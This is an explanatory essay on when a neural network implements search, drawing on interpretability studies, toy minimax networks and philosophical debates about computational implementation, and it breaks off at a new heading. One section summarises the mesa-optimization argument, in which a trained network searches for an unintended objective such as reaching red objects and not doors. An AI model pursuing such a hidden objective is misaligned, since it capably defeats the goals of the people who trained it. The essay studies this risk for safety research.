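# When does a neural network implement a search algorithm?

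## What does it mean to say that a network runs search?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. While the network processes an input, each hidden layer holds a list of numbers, one per unit, called its hidden state.

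Training a neural network starts with random weights. A training procedure runs the network on many examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network may play chess or translate text, but its makers can read every weight and hidden state and still not know what procedure the network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify that procedure by studying the network's internals. Some report that they have found search, meaning that some part of the network generates options, scores them, and selects the best one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports a finding of this general kind in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes "several analogues to classic online search" in a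 network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Functions and algorithms

A function only pairs each input with an output, while an algorithm is a series of steps that leads from the input to the output. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one can make 99 additions, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050, and both work for any other upper limit, so they are two algorithms for the same function. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which method produced them. The time a person takes to calculate might reveal the method, but a plain layered network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so its timing does not provide that clue.

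*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a task from an algorithm in a form that suits networks. A task is a function T from inputs x to outputs. An algorithm is one hypothesis about how to solve the task, represented as a graph without loops. The graph has input nodes, output nodes, and inner nodes that hold intermediate values, each computed by a fixed rule from the nodes that feed into it. The algorithm solves the task if running it on x yields T(x) for every x. Two algorithms for the same task therefore have the same inputs and outputs but can differ at every inner node. A network is a chain of functions, each of which turns one layer's hidden state into the next layer's.

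To say that a network runs search is to claim that the intermediate values of a search procedure correspond to something in the network's hidden states, and that they lead to the output in the way the procedure prescribes. Philosophers call this relation between a physical system and an abstract computation implementation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for a brain or a network to implement an algorithm. They recall that early answers were so loose that critics could say those answers made the matter trivial.

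A network's behaviour gives some evidence about the steps it runs. A single wrong answer shows that it is not running, without error, an algorithm that always gets the right one. Right answers are much weaker evidence, because many different procedures produce them. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, explains why with a construction. It divides the range of possible inputs into small intervals and gives each interval a pair of hidden units whose combined output is a bump as high as the function is there. With enough bumps, a network with one hidden layer matches any continuous function as closely as one likes, and it is in effect a lookup table. So a network that uses stored values can approximate any continuous function that a searching network computes, though the lookup network may have to be enormous.

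That argument concerns networks one could build, but trained networks with the same behavior also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. The networks had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, a task called running parity, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the parity. They overwrote a set of units with their values from a different sequence and checked whether the output now followed that other sequence more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

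Two networks with different numbers of units could still run the same algorithm, for example by tracking the same odd-or-even bit with more units or fewer. He and colleagues also construct a more clearly different pair, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple chain without recurrence, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay after the input. In the recurrent network the input reaches the output through every other unit, while in the chain it travels along a single path. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell the two systems apart, however many trials they run. Recording one interior unit as well distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

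Even after looking inside a network, researchers can disagree about which algorithm it runs, as they have over modular addition. This is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again at 12. A network can place each number a on a circle, at an angle θa, and work with the coordinates of that point. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on this task learn at least two algorithms. In the "Clock", the network adds the angles to get the point (cos(θa + θb), sin(θa + θb)), which is also on the circle. This requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. In the "Pizza", the network adds the coordinates of the two points to get (cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb). The result can lie anywhere in a disc, and later layers have to recover the answer from it. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and the strength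 of its attention, the mechanism by which such networks combine their inputs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that the earlier researchers had released. Instead of studying hidden units one by one, they grouped all the units that respond to the same frequency and plotted each group's activity. Both networks produced the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that both designs run one algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. A critic could object that networks whose hidden states have the same shape may still compute the answer in different steps. Both sides agreed about which function the networks compute, and they had complete access to the weights.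 The task is also small, with 3,481 possible inputs in the later experiments, where the numbers ran from 0 to 58. They still reached opposite conclusions about how networks perform it.

### The parts of a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that AI safety discussions usually start from. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior". For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by looking through possible shapes for one that would hold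 water.

A classical chess program lists the legal moves, scores each by estimating how good the resulting position is, compares the scores, and plays the highest-scoring move. These steps give four things to look for in a network: candidates, scores, a comparison of the scores, and a selection that depends on the comparison. The links between these parts matter as much as the parts themselves. If a program scored every legal move but then played whatever an opening book recommended, it would have candidates and scores, but its move would not depend on them, and it would be odd to say that it had found the move by search.

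In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) give a similar description of typical search algorithms, which generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the candidates. They also point out that a memorized book of the best chess openings and a much shorter program that looks ahead could in principle produce the same moves. They acknowledge that nobody quite knows what "search" covers beyond the textbook cases, and other people define it differently. As a working definition, search is choosing an output by considering several candidates, scoring them against an objective and selecting by score.

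### Why the claim matters for safety

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the steps a network takes matter even when its outputs are good, because good outputs in training don't guarantee good outputs elsewhere, and a network that searches could go wrong there in a particularly bad way.

Training is itself a search through possible settings of the weights for those that score well on an objective the engineers have chosen. If the trained network also searches, there is a second objective, by which the network scores its own candidates. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the second objective its mesa-objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, and training rewards outputs, so training won't remove a mesa-objective that leads to the right outputs during training.

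Their example is a network trained to walk through mazes and rewarded whenever it reaches a door. Suppose every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Now put the network in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If its internal objective was to reach something red, it will pass the doors and head efficiently for the red objects. Its skill at mazes has carried over to the new setting without the intended goal. A network that had only memorized the turns of its training mazes would more likely run into a wall. That failure is less worrying because it doesn't involve a capable system working towards something nobody asked for.

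Would training ever produce such a network, when it could produce a bundle of good habits instead? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of the trade-off. Imagine N different situations, each of which calls for its own way of acting. Training can supply P bits of optimization in total, where one bit is enough to halve the range of options. A network that contributes x bits of its own each time it runs costs f(x) bits of training to produce, and the rest of the budget gets shared out over the situations. Each situation then receives

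(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a network that searches uses 500 of them to gain 10 bits in each situation at run time. With 10 situations, training alone gives each one 100 bits, while the searching network gives it 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 situations, training alone gives 10 bits and the searching network gives 5 + 10 = 15. The two are equal at 50 situations. Variety favours search because the bits from training are divided among the situations, while search supplies its 10 bits in every one.

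A second argument is that a general method for finding a path through any maze has a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze. If training favors compact solutions, it could produce the general method even if that maze were the only training example.

The same paper lists several considerations on the other side. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on that game does not need to search. Search also uses computation every time the network runs, and for many of the networks of 2019 it seemed better to do most of the optimization during training. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy with questionable assumptions, and they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. That last concession seems the most important for the safety case, because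 finding search inside a network would be a reason to ask what objective the search serves but would not by itself show that the network has a dangerous one.

### A choice between left and right

A task small enough to check by hand can show what a claim about steps involves. You choose left, which has outcomes v1 and v2, or right, which has outcomes v3 and v4. Each outcome is worth either 0 or 1 to you. An opponent then picks whichever outcome on your chosen side is worse for you.

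The search solution looks one move ahead and scores two candidates, left and right. Going left leads to the smaller of v1 and v2, so the score of left is m1 = min(v1, v2). Likewise, the score of right is m2 = min(v3, v4). The solution then compares the scores and goes right only if m2 is greater than m1, so ties go left. Game theorists call this minimax.

Four values of 0 or 1 make 16 possible inputs, and a side scores 1 only when both of its outcomes are 1.

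| m1 (score of left) | m2 (score of right) | Number of inputs | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | left |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | left |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | right |

The correct answer is left for 13 of the 16 inputs and right for the other three, which are 0011, 0111 and 1011 in the order v1 v2 v3 v4. A network that always answered "left" would therefore be correct on 13 inputs. One that chose the side with the larger total would be correct on 14. It would fail on 0001 and 0010, where the right-hand side has the larger total but the opponent can still limit you to 0. Testing all 16 inputs reveals the mistakes of both networks. The three networks below make no mistakes.

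**The computing network** has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(v3 + v4 − 1)

If v1 and v2 are both 1, the first unit holds 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is 1, the total is 0, and if neither is, the total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. So h1 equals m1 on every input, and in the same way h2 equals m2. The lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) use the same unit, with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, to compute the logical operation AND. The output unit computes h2 − h1, and the answer is "right" if the result is positive. The hidden state retains rather little information about the input, since nine different inputs all produce the state (0, 0), and nothing computed after that layer can depend on which of the nine was given.

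Geiger and colleagues study a very similar network, which also has ReLU units and four inputs that are each 0 or 1. They compare it with an algorithm that has two intermediate values, one for whether the first two inputs match and one for whether the last two match.

**The table network** has 16 hidden units, one for each possible input. Each unit has a weight of +1 for every 1 in its pattern, a weight of −1 for every 0, and a bias of one minus the number of 1s. The unit for 0111 is ReLU(−v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 − 2), which equals 3 − 2 = 1 on the input 0111. Changing any digit of the input lowers the sum by at least 1, so the unit outputs 0 on every other input. Exactly one hidden unit is therefore on for each input, and its weight to the output is the stored answer, which is 1 for the three patterns where right is correct and 0 for the other thirteen. The lecture notes use a similar method, listing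 the inputs that make a function true, to prove that a network can compute any function of true-or-false inputs. That list would need only three entries for this game, but the table network keeps all sixteen, so its hidden state is different for every input.

**The copying network** is the table network, with its sixteen units and their stored answers unchanged, plus one more layer in front. The extra layer has four units, ReLU(v1) to ReLU(v4). Since the inputs are never negative, each of these units outputs the value it receives.

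For the input 0111, the hidden state in the computing network is (0, 1), the difference is 1, and the answer is "right". In the table network, the unit for 0111 activates, and its stored answer is "right". In the copying network, the first hidden state is (0, 1, 1, 1), and the rest happens as in the table network.

In a bigger game, the two networks would differ greatly in size. With ten outcomes on each side, the computing network would still need only two hidden units, because ReLU(v1 + … + v10 − 9) is 1 only when all ten outcomes are 1. The table network would need a unit for each of 1,048,576 inputs. This difference might make training more likely to produce the computing network. But size doesn't determine whether a network uses a table, and in the small game both networks are small enough to write out on a page.

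Most people will want to say that only the computing network searches. It computes a score for each side and bases its answer on the comparison, while the other two look up an answer that somebody worked out beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues would agree at least about the table, since they hold that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately can never be an optimizer.

Both halves of this verdict are open to challenge. The computing network consists of two AND operations and a subtraction. An equally accurate description is that it checks a fixed rule, "both outcomes on the right are 1, and those on the left are not both 1", which involves no candidates or scores. The table network does contain the scores in a sense, because on every input the four units whose patterns begin with 11 sum to m1 and the four whose patterns end with 11 sum to m2. But if that is enough,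 the copying layer seems to contain the scores too, even though it holds only the input, since ReLU(v1 + v2 − 1) extracts m1 from it just as easily.

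## Does every rock run every program?

The copying network seems to contain the scores of a search because anyone who knows the rules of the game can work them out from its copy of the input. Philosophers raised the same problem decades ago about rocks, walls and buckets of water.

Their debate uses a simple kind of abstract machine, the finite-state automaton. It has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Some automata also take inputs and produce outputs, so their tables have an entry for every combination of state and input.

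On the simple mapping account of implementation, a physical system implements an automaton if there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the automaton's states that preserves the automaton's transitions. If the automaton goes from state S to state S′, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to S, it must next go into one that maps to S′. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this account to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s.

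The account is attractive because it places no condition on materials, so silicon chips and brass cogs can run the same program. It also makes implementation objective, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, since whether a suitable mapping exists does not depend on who is looking.

Unfortunately, suitable mappings are very easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun, passing through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into its input.

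### Putnam's seven minutes

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam turned this kind of example into a general proof. He concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no input or output. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the proof and then criticizes it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

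An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through ABABABA in seven steps. Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from outside keep changing a rock in tiny ways, and Putnam infers that the rock's exact physical state never occurs twice.

Now divide the period into seven stages of one minute each. Let s1 be the collection of all the exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. No exact state recurs, so no two collections overlap. Then define two larger groups:

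a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

We map a to A and b to B. The rock is in a for the first minute, in b for the second, and so on, so it goes through abababa and, under the mapping, ABABABA. The same construction works for any rock and any automaton without input. We write down the sequence of states the automaton would go through and group the rock's stages to match.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are artificial groupings rather than real states of the rock, because there seems to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states to base it on. Sprevak adds that legitimate physical states are groupings too. For example, a rock can have the same thermal energy under countless arrangements of its particles.

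The same method makes a rock count as running a search. In the game of left and right, on the input 0111, the minimax solution scores left at 0, scores right at 1, and chooses right. A table network given the same input finds the entry for 0111 and reads off the stored answer. The method can match either sequence of steps to a rock's states over four minutes.

| Minute starting at | Rock's state | As a search | As a table lookup |
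|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | input 0111 received | input 0111 received |
| 12:01 | s2 | left scores 0 | entry for 0111 found |
| 12:02 | s3 | left scores 0, right scores 1 | stored answer read |
| 12:03 | s4 | answer is "right" | answer is "right" |

Whoever fills in the third column has to work out the scores first, since nobody could learn from the rock that right is the better choice. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected to Putnam's mappings on these grounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person making the mapping does the whole computation and then divides up the rock's states to fit it.

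Other philosophers made similar but less formal arguments than Putnam's. In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a pail of water contains so much microscopic activity that it might run a human being's program. William Lycan, who first discussed the pail in print in 1981, asked whether it might do so "simply by chance" and "for a brief period". John Searle held that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. A typical brick wall contains more than 10^25 moving atoms, and Searle thought that at least one pattern in their motion was almost certain to match the program. Sprevak notes that one could fairly ask Searle to produce the pattern. Putnam's construction is more troubling because it produces one.

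What philosophers call triviality arguments conclude that, under a given definition of implementation, nearly every system implements nearly every computation. If they succeed against every definition, then "this network implements a search" is true but doesn't distinguish the network from a brick.

### What the rock would have done

Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. An automaton's table also covers what would happen in other circumstances, and Chalmers argues that an implementation must match that part of the table too. If the table takes state a to state b, it must be true that if the system were in a, however it got there, it would go into b. Chalmers calls such a statement a strong conditional.

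The rock doesn't satisfy even the strong conditionals for A and B. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that, given the laws of nature and the conditions around the rock, being in state a determines that the rock will go into state b. But his argument uses the conditions throughout the following minute as well as those at the start. Chalmers considers this illegitimate because fixing everything that will act on the rock during that minute leaves nothing for its present state to determine.

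Most automata also have states that they don't visit on a particular run. Suppose the table includes an entry that leads from C to D, and the run never reaches C. Putnam's construction doesn't map any physical state to C, so there is no fact about what the rock would do if it were in C. The rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. The searching rock has the same defect. If the outcomes had been 1100, left would have been the correct choice, but the rock would have gone through the same four states, with the same labels.

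Putnam objected to demands of this sort. On one well-known theory, he replied, statements about what would have happened depend on which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and similarity is a vaguer idea than implementation. Chalmers answers that strong conditionals need no measure of similarity. They require only that a system in state a goes into state b in all situations, or nearly all, just as a law of nature holds generally and not only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

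*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues that possibilities that never come up can't matter, at least for conscious experience. Bishop's example is a robot whose program gives it an experience of red while its camera faces a red square. Because the input is fixed, the program never takes most of its branches. These unused branches can be deleted one at a time until only a single unbranching sequence of states remains, and any open system can match that sequence by Putnam's method. Bishop finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some point because a branch that never ran was deleted.

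According to Bishop, Chalmers replies that the first robot is sensitive to its input, while the last one "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answers by imagining a broken camera that keeps sending the image of a red square whatever is in front of it. The first robot would then be as insensitive to its surroundings as the last one, although its program and data would not have changed.

This may be a serious problem for theories that explain consciousness by computation. It is a much weaker objection to claims about algorithms, because deleting an unused branch can change which algorithm a system runs. On the input 0111, the first hidden unit of the computing network holds 0. Replacing that unit with a constant 0 changes nothing in the run on 0111, but on 1111 the altered network answers "right" when the correct answer is "left". It now checks only the right-hand side instead of comparing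 two scores. A researcher who recorded only the run on 0111 could not have told the two networks apart.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that strong conditionals, though necessary, exclude surprisingly little. Adding two simple parts to the rock, a clock and a dial, is enough to satisfy them for any automaton without input. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The dial can be in any of a large number of states and stays in whichever one it is set to.

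A four-state automaton could have a table that leads from A to B, from B to A, from C to D and from D to C. Let [3,1] be the state of the system when its clock is at 3 and its dial is at 1. One possible mapping assigns every odd clock state to A and every even one to B while the dial is at 1, and every odd clock state to C and every even one to D while the dial is at 2.

On the actual run the dial is at 1, so the system alternates between A and B. But the dial also makes it true that if the system were in C, it would go into D. The system is in C when its dial is at 2 and its clock is at an odd number, and the clock will advance to the next even number regardless of outside conditions, which puts the system in D. If the automaton has more states that the run never visits, the dial needs more positions. The clock also has to run forever, because a last state would have no successor, so Chalmers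 assumes an infinite sequence of clock states.

These conditions are easy to meet. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a dial, for example in the marks on a rock, and probably a clock. Sprevak notes that putting a wristwatch inside the object would supply both.

Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind or anything else of interest. Each state has exactly one successor, so the whole table is just a few sequences of states that end in loops, a structure that even a wind-up toy has. When an automaton takes input, the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input, and a clock that ignores its surroundings can't reproduce that.

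### A device that remembers its inputs

Inputs and outputs also restrict the mapping. A wall has no keyboard, so it can't run a word processor if the inputs have to be keystrokes. This restriction works only if whoever makes the mapping can't freely choose what counts as an input. Otherwise, as Sprevak points out, one could treat the changing states of a thin layer around the rock as inputs and outputs, and repeat Putnam's trick there. Neural networks leave little room for this, because their designers decide what the input and output numbers stand for.

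Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton with the wrong inputs and outputs, but argued that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton that has that behavior. Chalmers objects that the mapping again covers only the inputs that actually arrived. Extending it to other inputs can lead to a contradiction. If two inputs would put the system into the same physical state but the automaton into different states, one physical state would have to map to two states of the automaton.

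An input memory removes the contradiction. It is a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs, such as a notebook in which someone writes down each input as it arrives. We can map each state of the memory to the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. Since no two histories leave the memory in the same state, the mapping is always consistent. A dial covers any states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state. All the strong conditionals now hold, including those about inputs that never arrive, so every system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior.

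Chalmers illustrates the result with a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives. A prime-testing automaton works out by exhaustive calculation whether the number it receives is prime, but outputs zero either way, so the two behave identically. If the simple device also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the prime-testing automaton. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" but adds that "we are stuck with it" for automata of this type.

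Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states are organized, while behaviorists hold that it depends only on how the system is disposed to behave. If any system with the right behavior has the right internal organization, functionalism turns into behaviorism. Under Chalmers's version of the result, it almost does, because two people who behave alike would have the same mental states as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. A giant lookup table of the kind Ned Block described in 1981 might have those mental states too.

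The copying network has an input memory because its copying layer is in a different state for each of the sixteen inputs. A plain layered network handles one input at a time, so its history is just the current input. We can group the copying layer's states by the scores that a search would assign. The three states that map to "left 0, right 1" always lead to the answer "right", and the other thirteen always lead to "left". The network doesn't need a dial, because every combination of scores occurs on some input.

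So the copying network implements the search, if implementation requires only a mapping that satisfies the strong conditionals. The table network does too, since its sixteen-unit layer is also in a different state for every input. The computing network implements the search in the obvious way, but its hidden layer fits fewer other descriptions. For example, suppose a procedure also counts how many of the four outcomes are 1. A mapping can recover the count from the copying layer, but not from the computing network's hidden layer, where the state (0, 0) arises when the count is 0, 1 or 2. Under this definition, a layer that has processed its input less implements more algorithms.

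### States with separate parts

Automata of this type are poor at telling algorithms apart. Each state is a single item with no internal structure, and by a standard theorem that Chalmers cites, any two such automata with the same input-output behavior implement a common simpler one. In the game of left and right, once the simplest automaton has received all four outcomes, it needs only two states, one that leads to "left" and one that leads to "right", and it keeps no separate scores.

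Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values, [S1, S2, …, Sn], and a separate rule for each value determines what it becomes next, given the current list and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate part for each value, and Chalmers requires these parts to occupy different physical regions. The mapping then works part by part, and every combination of the parts' states must lead to the right next state.

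For the search, the list would be [m1, m2], the scores of the two sides. If each hidden unit counts as a physical region, the computing network passes because it has a separate unit for each score. The table network fails at its sixteen-unit layer because the four units whose activations sum to m1 and the four whose activations sum to m2 both include the unit for 1111. No other division of the sixteen units helps, because any set large enough to determine one score overlaps every set large enough to determine the other.

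Most people wanted this verdict about the table, but the copying network meets Chalmers's definition for a search if we count the two layers after the copy as one step, even though those layers are a lookup table. Two of its copying units hold v1 and v2, which together determine m1, and the other two hold v3 and v4, which determine m2. Every state of the first pair occurs with every state of the second pair on some input, and the correct answer always follows.

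Chalmers knew that some false implementations survive, though the ones he discusses are enormous. Suppose each part of a three-part system records the entire previous state of all three parts along with the new input. It needs the other parts' old values because its new value generally depends on them, and a record of the inputs alone would not include them. A mapping can then assign the right value to each part, but the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer than at the start, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers infers that no physically possible system could implement a complex automaton in this way.

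That reassurance depends on a large number of steps. A brain takes a great many, but a layered network takes only about as many as it has layers. In three steps the records would grow by a factor of 27, which is no obstacle, and the copying network needs only one copy of four numbers.

Chalmers still wants to exclude the enormous systems and suggests two ways to do it. One is a uniformity condition, which requires the same causal mechanism to underlie each transition in the automaton's table. The other would require the parts to be causally relevant to what the system does next. A uniformity condition might well exclude the copying network, which reaches its answers through sixteen separate entries. But Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to spell out either condition, and leaves both for later work.

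### What counts as a separate part?

Sprevak argues that the remedy depends almost entirely on the word "independent". A list of values can easily be turned into a single number by raising 2 to the first value, 3 to the second, 5 to the third, and so on, then multiplying the results. The score pairs [0,0], [1,0], [0,1] and [1,1] become 1, 2, 3 and 6. An automaton with those four numbers as its states has no parts, but it goes through the same transitions as the original. So writing states as lists adds nothing unless each value must belong to a separate physical part.

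Sprevak does not think separate regions are always necessary. A computer could store several values in the same place at different frequencies, as radio stations share the same air. Some early computers stored values as pulses that travelled through one tube of mercury at different times. Ordinary computers also move values between memory locations without changing the computation. A neural network might likewise compute two scores, each as a sum over many units, with some units contributing to both. If its later layers extracted and compared those sums, it would be odd to deny that the network had scored the options merely because the scores shared some units.

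Chalmers had already raised the case of moving memory and suggested that a looser kind of independence might handle it. But some independence is still needed. Chalmers shows that without it, any system that implements the single-item version of an automaton also implements the version with parts, so requiring parts would not exclude any more systems.

Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. We can choose several regions of a rock that share borders. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton we choose, and the changes at the borders can serve as the inputs and outputs between them. The rock as a whole then goes through the transitions of a combinatorial-state automaton. This construction matches only what actually happens. Sprevak says that adding the strong conditionals is "not hard" but doesn't show how, and Chalmers's calculation about the tripling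 records suggests that it is very hard over any long run.

Sprevak also objects that a list of values leaves out the differences between kinds of parts. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape that holds data and a head that acts on it. When the machine is rewritten as a combinatorial-state automaton, the tape squares and the head become entries in one list, and nothing in the definition requires the system to treat them differently. Similarly, a search's candidates, scores and final choice all become values in a list, so the definition would need a further condition to specify what makes one of those values a score.

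### The bucket that sells Coke

Peter Godfrey-Smith devised a triviality argument in 2009 that tries to avoid the weaknesses of earlier ones. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* explains it using a simple vending machine. A Coke costs 15 cents, and the machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It has three states, one each for holding 0, 5 and 10 cents, and three outputs: nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents in change.

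If the coins are dropped into a bucket of water instead, each one leaves the water in a new physical state and sends out a unique pattern of ripples. The pattern depends on all the coins so far, so the bucket in effect has an input memory. After up to three coins there are 15 possible histories. Six of them correspond to the machine with no money in it, four to the machine with 5 cents, and five to the machine with 10 cents. The bucket then needs only an output device that sorts the ripples into the three outputs. Godfrey-Smith calls this outer layer the transducer layer, and claims that a suitable change to it can make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent.

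An obvious reply is that the sorting device does the computing and the water only stores a record. Godfrey-Smith would require the physical states grouped under one label to be physically similar. Others would require the mapping to be simple, or would forbid the physical states to carry more information about the computation than the computational states do. Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would not change the system's later behavior. Swapping two states of the water would change the ripples that later coins produce, and the output device would need rebuilding. But if the copying network's copies of 0011 and 0111, which both map to "left 0, right 1", were swapped, the answer would still be "right".

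Schiller holds that Godfrey-Smith's argument also extends to combinatorial-state automata. Chalmers's requirement that the parts work in every combination is an obstacle, because ripples in one part of a bucket would hardly fit with ripples made by different coins in another part. But the requirement may be too strict. A person's brain changes with age and might run the same program at 20 and at 60, yet nobody would expect it to work with half in a state typical of age 20 and the other half in a state typical of age 60.

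### One device, two computations

The bucket and the rock rely on suspicious groupings. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir accepts that Chalmers has dealt with the rock, but describes a device that doesn't rely on such groupings. It is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage counts as low below 2.5, middling between 2.5 and 5, and high above 5. The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middling otherwise.

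If only a high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. If medium voltages also count as 1, the gate computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Both groupings are simple ranges of the same physical quantity, and both satisfy all the strong conditionals. Shagrir shows that one can build larger circuits out of such gates. One chain of four gates performs AND, AND, AND, AND under the first grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second.

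The choice of grouping matters for claims of search. In the game of left and right, the opponent picks whichever outcome is worse for you, so a side's score is the AND of its two outcomes. Shagrir's gate could compute that score under one grouping. Under the other, it computes the OR, which would be the right score if a friend were picking the better outcome for you.

Chalmers is not troubled by cases like this. A computer can run two programs at once, and he accepts that a single physical object could likewise have two minds. There is still an objective fact about which descriptions are true of a system, and only the choice among the true ones depends on our interests. That seems a fair answer to the charge that implementation depends on the observer. It helps less if a researcher wants to know which objective a network's search serves, since two answers could both be true.

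### How much is left

The requirement to match what would have happened still excludes a great deal, as a device with ten states and two possible inputs shows. A ten-state automaton with two inputs has a table of 20 entries, each of which can be any of the ten states, so there are 10^20 possible tables. The device, however, has only one causal structure. If each of its states maps to a different state of the automaton, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the labels, and each way fits exactly one table. The device therefore implements at most about one in 28 trillion of these automata, and the ones it does implement differ only in the names of their states.

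The count rules out much less when several physical states can share a label. There are 1,024 ways to label ten states with two labels, but only 16 possible tables for a two-state automaton with two inputs, so counting alone rules out none of them. Clocks, dials and input memories all depend on having many more physical states than the automaton has. For example, after 20 binary inputs, an input memory can be in any of more than a million states. The count also assumes that the system has a definite number of states, which is reasonable for a digital device but not for a rock.

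Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, concludes that Chalmers's notion of implementation, perhaps with some modifications, avoids the worst triviality results. Shagrir also thinks that a system can implement an automaton without computing anything, as stomachs and hurricanes do. Some philosophers accept the loose mappings and deny that they do any harm.

Requiring the right causal structure excludes Putnam's rock and Searle's wall, but it excludes much less for a trained network. A trained network already has the right inputs and outputs and responds lawfully to every input. Its early layers may also preserve the whole input, which would give it the memory that Chalmers had to add to simpler devices. The network can satisfy every strong conditional in a description of search. If its hidden states are grouped differently, it can also satisfy every strong conditional in a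 description of some other procedure that gives the same answers.

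## How does causal abstraction test whether a network implements an algorithm?

Researchers can change any hidden state in a neural network while it runs and see what happens to the output, which is very hard to do with a rock or a brain. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to use such experiments to test whether a network implements an algorithm. If a network implements a search algorithm that chooses between left and right by comparing two scores, then overwriting one score in the network should change its choice in the same way as overwriting that score in the algorithm.

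Reading a hidden state gives weaker evidence than changing it. A common method is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some property of the input from the hidden state. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Similarly, a probe on the table network could compute m1, the score of left, perfectly by adding up the four units whose patterns begin with 11, but overwriting those units never changes the network's answer.

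### Causal models and interventions

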